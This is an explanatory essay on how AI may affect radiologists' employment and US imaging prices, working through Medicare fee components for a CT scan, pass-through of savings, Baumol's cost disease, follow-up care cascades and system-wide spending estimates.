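Most AI tools of the past decade looked for a single finding, so they are also weak evidence of how the next decade's tools will affect jobs. Licensing, Medicare's payment rules and other obstacles outside the software are better evidence that radiologists will stay employed.

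Some hospital executives would like to replace radiologists with AI. At a panel in New York on March 25, 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs the city's public hospital system, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," provided hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Sandra Scott, who runs a group of Brooklyn hospitals with tight margins, replied that this would be "a game-changer," according to Boles Blogs. Both have budgets to protect, so they are keener on savings than a practice that earns its income from reading fees. Their remarks are evidence of what some employers would do if the rules changed, but they don't show that the software is ready.

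David Lubarsky, another hospital chief on the panel, later said that people had misrepresented his view. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him as saying he meant only that AI correctly reads an essentially negative scan of a low-risk patient 99.97% of the time. As he worded it, the figure covers scans that are already negative, so it measures how rarely the software raises a false alarm on them. A hospital that wants to stop reading those scans needs to know how often the software calls a scan negative when the patient has cancer.

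In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth replies to Katz that removing the radiologist would leave nobody clearly responsible for a mistake. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals employed fewer of them. His objection is still valid, and Katz would need to answer it. But Seth also thinks it "highly likely" that autonomous reading will become viable, so the two disagree mainly about when that will happen.

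For now, most hospitals aren't trying to cut staff. The radiologist shortage is pushing them to buy AI to add capacity rather than replace radiologists, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), which describes a report by a company that sells market data. The same software would let hospitals leave vacant posts unfilled if the backlog of scans cleared.

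Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" radiology practices, which claim to make radiologists more efficient and in some cases to diagnose patients better. These claims are unproven so far, but such practices could reduce employment without dismissing anybody. For example, a practice that needs 80 radiologists for work that takes 100 elsewhere can underbid an older practice for a hospital's contract.

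This would be easiest with remote reading, because a hospital can change supplier without changing its on-site staff. In the April 2026 analysis of job listings, 49.3% of openings at radiology groups owned by private equity required no physical presence, compared with 12.8% at hospital systems. Radiologists in those remote jobs can earn well today, but they spend most of their time reading scans, the part of the work at which AI is improving fastest.

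## Whether savings reach prices and total spending

A radiology practice that needs fewer radiologists for the same work has lower costs, but patients, employers and taxpayers benefit only if it charges them less. The possible saving on each scan is also fairly small, because most of the price is for things other than reading it.

### The bill for one CT scan

Medicare's 2026 price for a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis with contrast dye is $300.61 at a doctor's office or imaging centre, according to *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables 7xxxx series*, a list of Medicare's rates. The professional component is $83.84, or 28% of the total, and the technical component is $216.77. The effect of AI on the price is then:

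fall in price = professional share × fraction of the reading cost saved × fraction passed on − AI fee as a share of the price

If AI cuts the cost of reading by a quarter, it saves $20.96. A quarter is roughly the share of time that Northwestern's drafts saved on CT reports. The last column adds an invented $5 software fee.

| Share of saving passed on | New price | Fall in price | Extra scans that would cancel it | Price with a $5 AI fee |
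|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $279.65 | 7.0% | 7.5% | $284.65 |
| Half | $290.13 | 3.5% | 3.6% | $295.13 |
| None | $300.61 | 0 | 0 | $305.61 |

American radiology caseloads have recently grown by a little over 3% a year, so the cost of extra scans would offset even the largest of these savings in a little over two years. Payers would still be better off than they would have been without AI if those scans would have happened anyway, although the saving would not be visible in total spending. If AI caused the extra scans, their cost would cancel the saving.

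A quarter is also a generous assumption, because the professional component covers overheads and malpractice insurance as well as the radiologist's time. *CPT Code 74177*, a page on this scan by the billing company D3rx, puts the doctor's work at 1.77 of the scan's 8.99 RVUs, or about $59. Saving a quarter of that would cut the price by 4.9% at most.

The professional share varies a lot between scans. Without contrast dye, the same CT scan costs $183.04 and the reading fee hardly changes, so reading makes up 44% of the price. For a typical ankle X-ray, it makes up 23%, or $8.35 of $37.08. Hospital outpatient departments get a different technical payment, which depends on the group that Medicare puts the scan in. The American College of Radiology's summary, *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (HOPPS) Final Rule*, lists payments of $179.20, $356.43 and $800.90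 for the three groups that cover imaging with contrast. In the middle group, an $83.84 reading would be 19% of the combined bill.

Any separate AI fee above $20.96 would make this scan more expensive, even if the payer got the whole saving. Medicare's existing AI fees are far higher. The American College of Radiology reports an add-on of up to $137.53 for the CT triage tool when hospitals use it on inpatients. In hospital outpatient care, Medicare pays $877.34 for the heart-artery analysis and $950.50 for software that measures plaque in the same arteries. These two fees cover measurements that an ordinary reading doesn't include, but they are still much larger than what faster reading could save.

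Medicare's payments can also be large compared with what hospitals say the software costs them. For a program that estimates the risk of lung cancer from a CT scan, hospitals' claims implied an average cost of about $60 per use, which would have justified a fee of $75.50. ACR reports that CMS kept the fee at $650.50 because it didn't want to cut the payment by nearly 90% in one year and thought the manufacturer's figures might be more accurate than the claims. CMS may be right, since there were fewer than 500 claims, but if the claims are accurate, Medicare is paying more than ten times what the software costs hospitals.

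### Why the saving may stay with the provider

CMS had worried for years that imaging fees didn't reflect gains in efficiency, according to a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody, *CMS proposes efficiency adjustment to the valuation of physician work RVUs* (2025). CMS responded with the 2.5% cut in work RVUs in 2026. Yet the fee for reading this CT scan rose that year from $83.45 to $83.84, because an increase in the conversion factor more than offset the cut.

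Cutting the work RVUs by 2.5% lowers the total payment by less than 2.5%, because the other RVUs stay the same, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer* (2025). For the CT scan, the cut lowers the payment by about $1.50, or 0.5% of the price. CMS plans to make another cut every three years, according to ACR's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2026 MPFS Final Rule*. If each one were 2.5%, the radiologist's work RVUs would be a quarter lower after the twelfth cut, in 2059. Taxpayers still wouldn't save money, because CMS has to offset such changes, as it did in 2026 by raising the conversion factor by 0.49%.

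Doctors object to the policy altogether. ASNC's *May 2026 Efficiency Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2026), from a society of heart-imaging specialists, argues that CMS has no evidence that services become more efficient indefinitely, and that new technology often adds to a doctor's time. The society's members lose income from the cut, but they are right that some AI tools add to a doctor's time. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment took 4% longer when they could see the AI's predictions.

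Commercial insurers negotiate their prices, so they could ask for a discount when a hospital's costs fall. How much they get depends on whether they have an alternative. In a competitive market, a hospital that kept the whole $20.96 saving could lose patients to a cheaper rival. That risk is much lower for a hospital that insurers can't leave out of their networks. In the simplest textbook model, a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any fall in its costs. The model leaves out bargaining between hospitals and insurers, so half is only a rough guide.

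Many American hospitals have this kind of power. *Medical cost trend*, the consulting firm PwC's forecast for 2027, cites KFF research that found one or two health systems controlled inpatient care in 47% of metropolitan areas in 2024. It also cites a GAO finding that mergers between hospitals and doctors' practices were associated with a 17% rise in commercial prices for office visits and a 3% to 5% rise for inpatient care. Imaging is probably somewhat more competitive than inpatient care, because free-standing centres can offer scans without running a hospital.

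Insurers face more competition than hospitals do. The bank UBS expects AI to lower insurers' administrative costs, but it expects the gains to be "competed away over time" because every insurer can buy similar tools, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable*. UBS expects large for-profit hospital chains to invest in AI faster than non-profit ones and possibly to keep that advantage for a while. If UBS is right, customers are more likely to benefit when an insurer saves money than when a hospital does.

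The people who ultimately pay don't push hard for lower prices either. *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that employers and workers mostly want insurance that covers a wide choice of doctors. A federal tax break also pays part of the cost of employers' health plans, and it grows as the plans get more expensive. Pearson adds that most employers can't tell whether a provider's AI is reducing the employer's spending or only improving the provider's margins. Patients have even less reason to shop around, because someone who pays 20% of the CT bill would save only about $4 if the full $20.96 came off it.

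### Baumol's cost disease

Costs can also rise in the parts of the service that don't use AI. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why with the example of a string quartet. Four musicians take as long to play a piece as they did two centuries ago, while factory workers now produce and earn far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or fewer people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Health care seems susceptible to it, since AEI notes that health care productivity has long grown more slowly than average.

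If a $300 scan includes $84 for the reading and $216 for everything else, and AI made the reading free, the price would drop to $216. But if wages rise by 2% a year more than inflation, and the technologist, the receptionist and the rest of the staff don't get any faster, the price would be back at $300, after inflation, in about 17 years. This assumes the whole $216 goes to wages. If half of it pays for scanners and buildings whose prices only keep up with inflation, the price would take about 29 years to return to $300.

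A gradual improvement has less effect on the price. If reading gets 5% cheaper every year while the other $216 rises by 2% a year, the total stays almost flat in the first year and reaches about $314 after ten. By then, reading accounts for only 16% of the price, so another 5% cut in its cost saves less than the first one did. To keep the price down, AI would also have to speed up the work of technologists and office staff.

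Success with AI in other industries could add to hospitals' labor costs. If AI makes workers elsewhere more productive and employers pay them more, hospitals will have to raise pay to keep their staff. But if AI replaces many office workers instead, more people might compete for hospital jobs, and hospital wages could grow more slowly.

Baumol thought health care would remain affordable despite the cost disease. A country whose other industries keep getting more productive can spend a larger share of its income on scans and still have more left over for everything else. Rising health spending alone therefore doesn't show that AI has failed.

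### Care that follows the scan

A scan can lead to spending beyond the scan itself. Harvard health economist Michael Chernew said at a conference session in March 2026 that AI could make imaging faster and more accessible, which could lead to more scans, more detected abnormalities and more follow-up procedures, according to AJMC's *Experts Weigh Cost-Saving Promises of AI in Health Care* (2026). Hannah Neprash, an economist at the University of Minnesota, described the same risk as a "care cascade", in which one finding leads to a series of tests and treatments.

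A few such findings can use up the saving. If the CT scan shows a spot on the liver, the doctor may order an MRI to identify it. Medicare pays $336.35 for an abdominal MRI without and then with contrast, which is more than it pays for the CT scan. If AI led to six or seven extra MRIs for every 100 CT scans, they would cancel the full saving of $20.96 per CT scan. If payers got only half of the saving, about three extra MRIs would cancel their share.

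Doctors find many unexpected abnormalities without AI. O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, combined earlier reviews and reported incidental findings on about 45% of chest CT scans. The share of findings that turned out to be cancer ranged from under 5% in the adrenal gland to 42% in the breast, so follow-up is much easier to justify for a breast finding than for an adrenal one. Software that flags both without helping doctors tell which findings matter would probably add a lot of tests.

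The prostate AI model in SCARLET-1 led to many more unnecessary biopsies in one group of men and fewer in another. In the LungIMPACT trial, experts rejected most of the disputed nodules that the AI software had marked, so a human check can stop many false alarms before they lead to scans. A hospital that dropped this check to save on reading costs could end up paying for some of those scans.

Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike a false alarm, which ends when a test comes back clear, it leads to treatment. In South Korea, clinics began offering cheap ultrasound checks of the neck alongside a national cancer screening programme. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that by 2011 doctors there were diagnosing thyroid cancer at about 15 times the 1993 rate, while deaths from it hardly changed. Most of the patients had surgery. No AI was involved,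 but the example is relevant to any technology that makes looking for disease cheaper. Some of the extra cancers found in the Swedish mammography trial may also never have caused symptoms.

Finding disease earlier can also save money. Neprash gives the example of software that models the heart's arteries from a CT scan, which can spare patients an invasive test and let them start statins sooner. If the invasive test cost $3,000 (an invented figure), the $877 software would pay for itself if about three in ten patients avoided the test. Software that shortens hospital stays could save even more, because a day in hospital costs far more than reading a scan.

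Prevention is less likely to save money, because a health system has to treat many people to help one. Neprash lists low bone mass found on an old CT scan as a finding that could start a care cascade, but treating it can also prevent a broken hip. Suppose, using invented figures, that checking and treating each flagged patient costs $1,000 and a broken hip costs $50,000. The software saves money if treatment prevents more than one broken hip for every 50 people flagged. If it prevents one for every 100, the health system spends $100,000 to avoid a $50,000 fracture. Many people would still consider that worthwhile, since a broken hip can end an older person's independence.

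### Estimates for the whole health system

Economists would call the second version of that programme cost-effective if the extra health is worth the extra $50,000. People often confuse this with saving money. A clinical AI tool that studies find cost-effective may therefore still raise total spending.

Pearson cites a 2025 systematic review in *npj Digital Medicine* which concluded that many cost-effectiveness studies of AI "may overestimate benefits" because they omit indirect costs and spending on infrastructure. The stroke software modelled in Calgary, for example, would have looked far more profitable if the model had left out its running costs.

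The most widely quoted estimate of what AI could save the whole American health system is $200 billion to $360 billion a year, or 5% to 10% of health spending. Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) calculated it in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* by adding up the savings from particular uses of AI across hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers. They thought the health system could achieve these savings within five years with the technology of the time, without harming quality or access. The economist David Cutler, a co-author, later argued that falling use of imaging had reduced the need for more radiologists.

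Nearly four of the five years have passed, and AI has improved far more than the estimate assumed, but there is no sign of the savings in total spending. Chernew put recent spending growth at about 7% a year, with projections of 5% to 6% for the coming years. The estimate could still be right, because spending might have grown faster without AI, and the researchers were describing what wider adoption could save rather than predicting that it would happen. Still, the lack of visible savings is a reason not to quote the figure as a forecast. Even if the whole saving arrived at once, a year or so of 7% growth would return spending to its starting level.

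Insurers expect AI to raise their costs in the near future. PwC surveyed and interviewed actuaries at 27 American health plans, which cover more than 103 million people through employers. PwC projects that the cost of treating a patient in those plans will rise by 9% in 2027 if benefits stay the same. Nearly 70% of those surveyed ranked AI-enabled documentation and coding among the three biggest causes of rising costs, and about 20% ranked it first. Around 65% ranked the prices that providers negotiate in their top three.

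PwC doesn't state how much of the 9% comes from AI. It ranks causes by how far each is expected to push costs above their historical trend, so a new cause can rank first even if an older one accounts for more spending. The list also includes drugs, mental health care and out-of-network bills. The actuaries work for companies that pay these bills and may find it convenient to blame hospitals' software, though those companies also lose money if the forecasts are bad.

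Insurers estimate that the current effect is small. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association blames AI billing tools for $942 million in extra spending over two years, according to LaPointe. It expected to see more treatment if patients were really sicker. Its member insurers cover about a third of Americans. Even if the national figure were three times as large, it would be about $1.4 billion a year, or less than 0.03% of the roughly $5 trillion in national health spending. AI-assisted coding could become a much bigger problem as the tools spread, but so far it explains very little of the rise in total spending.

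Predictions differ on how AI will affect health care costs in the long run. Bob Kocher, a partner at the venture capital firm Venrock, told Axios that American health care is already very good at producing billable services, and that AI will speed up spending growth by producing more of them. He also expects it to bring promising but expensive new drugs to market. Hossein Estiri of Harvard Medical School thinks enthusiasm for AI billing will fade and health systems will turn to uses that keep people healthier, which should lower costs. Paul Markovich, who runs the parent company of the insurer Blue Shield of California, expects companies to use AI in their own interest, but thinks it will eventually remove a lot of administrative cost.

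The optimists' case is probably strongest on administration, which accounts for roughly 15% to 25% of American health spending, according to AJMC, far more than radiologists' readings do. If AI removed a fifth of it, total spending would fall by 3% to 5%. Chernew is doubtful because the same technology that helps insurers spot aggressive coding also helps providers code more aggressively. Neprash also gives reasons for hope, such as automated call centres and less turnover among burnt-out clinicians, but she thinks nobody can tell yet whether AI will raise or lower spending overall. That seems right for total spending, although the evidence on prices is more discouraging.

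### When prices have fallen

Prices for health services sometimes fall, usually because a payer cuts them or patients can go somewhere cheaper, and seldom because the provider's costs fell. For example, Medicare's payment to hospital outpatient departments for the heart-artery analysis fell 14%, from $1,017.39 in 2025 to $877.34 in 2026. Medicare bases the rate on the costs hospitals report for a group of tests, and for this analysis they had reported an average of only about $279. CMS suspects a billing error distorted that figure. In doctors' offices, where Medicare uses a different method, the price of the same analysis rose 5.8%.

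Congress can also cut prices directly. A law passed in early 2006 capped Medicare's payment for the technical component of many scans in doctors' offices at the hospital outpatient rate, starting in 2007. For the CT scan in the worked example, the technical component is 72% of the price, so cutting it by 10% would save $21.68. That is slightly more than AI would save by cutting the cost of the reading by a quarter, even if the payer received the whole saving.

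A cut saves taxpayers more if CMS doesn't have to spread the money over other services. In 2026, Medicare stopped paying hospital-owned clinics away from the main hospital more than it pays doctors' offices for giving patients certain drugs, such as infusions. ACR reports that CMS expects this to save $290 million in the first year, $220 million for Medicare and $70 million for patients. CMS used a legal power that let it keep these savings, but it has to spread the money from the efficiency cut to radiologists' fees over other services.

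Competition can also work when patients have help choosing. Sze-jung Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Price Transparency for MRIs Increased Use of Less Costly Providers and Triggered Provider Competition*, studied a programme that told insured patients about cheaper places to have the MRI scan their doctor had ordered. The cost per scan fell by $220, or 18.7%, compared with scans for patients who didn't get this help. Hospitals' prices also moved closer to those of other imaging centres, which suggests some providers responded to losing business. The programme saved a much larger share of the price than the 7% in the worked example, without any change in how radiologists read the scans.

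AEI wants to build on this by using AI to search the price data that hospitals now have to publish, then sharing the savings with workers who choose cheaper care. Pearson proposes that employers tie payments to measured results. Kocher thinks companies would adopt AI to lower total costs if payers rewarded them for doing so. All three proposals depend on a buyer who can refuse the old price. An employer can realistically do that in a city with several imaging centres, but it is much harder where one hospital owns most of the scanners.

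The price of reading a scan could fall first in remote radiology, where AI-native practices could underbid older ones. If such a practice charged a hospital $63 for a reading that used to cost $84, the hospital would save $21 per scan, but the patient's insurer would still pay the old price until it negotiated a new one with the hospital.
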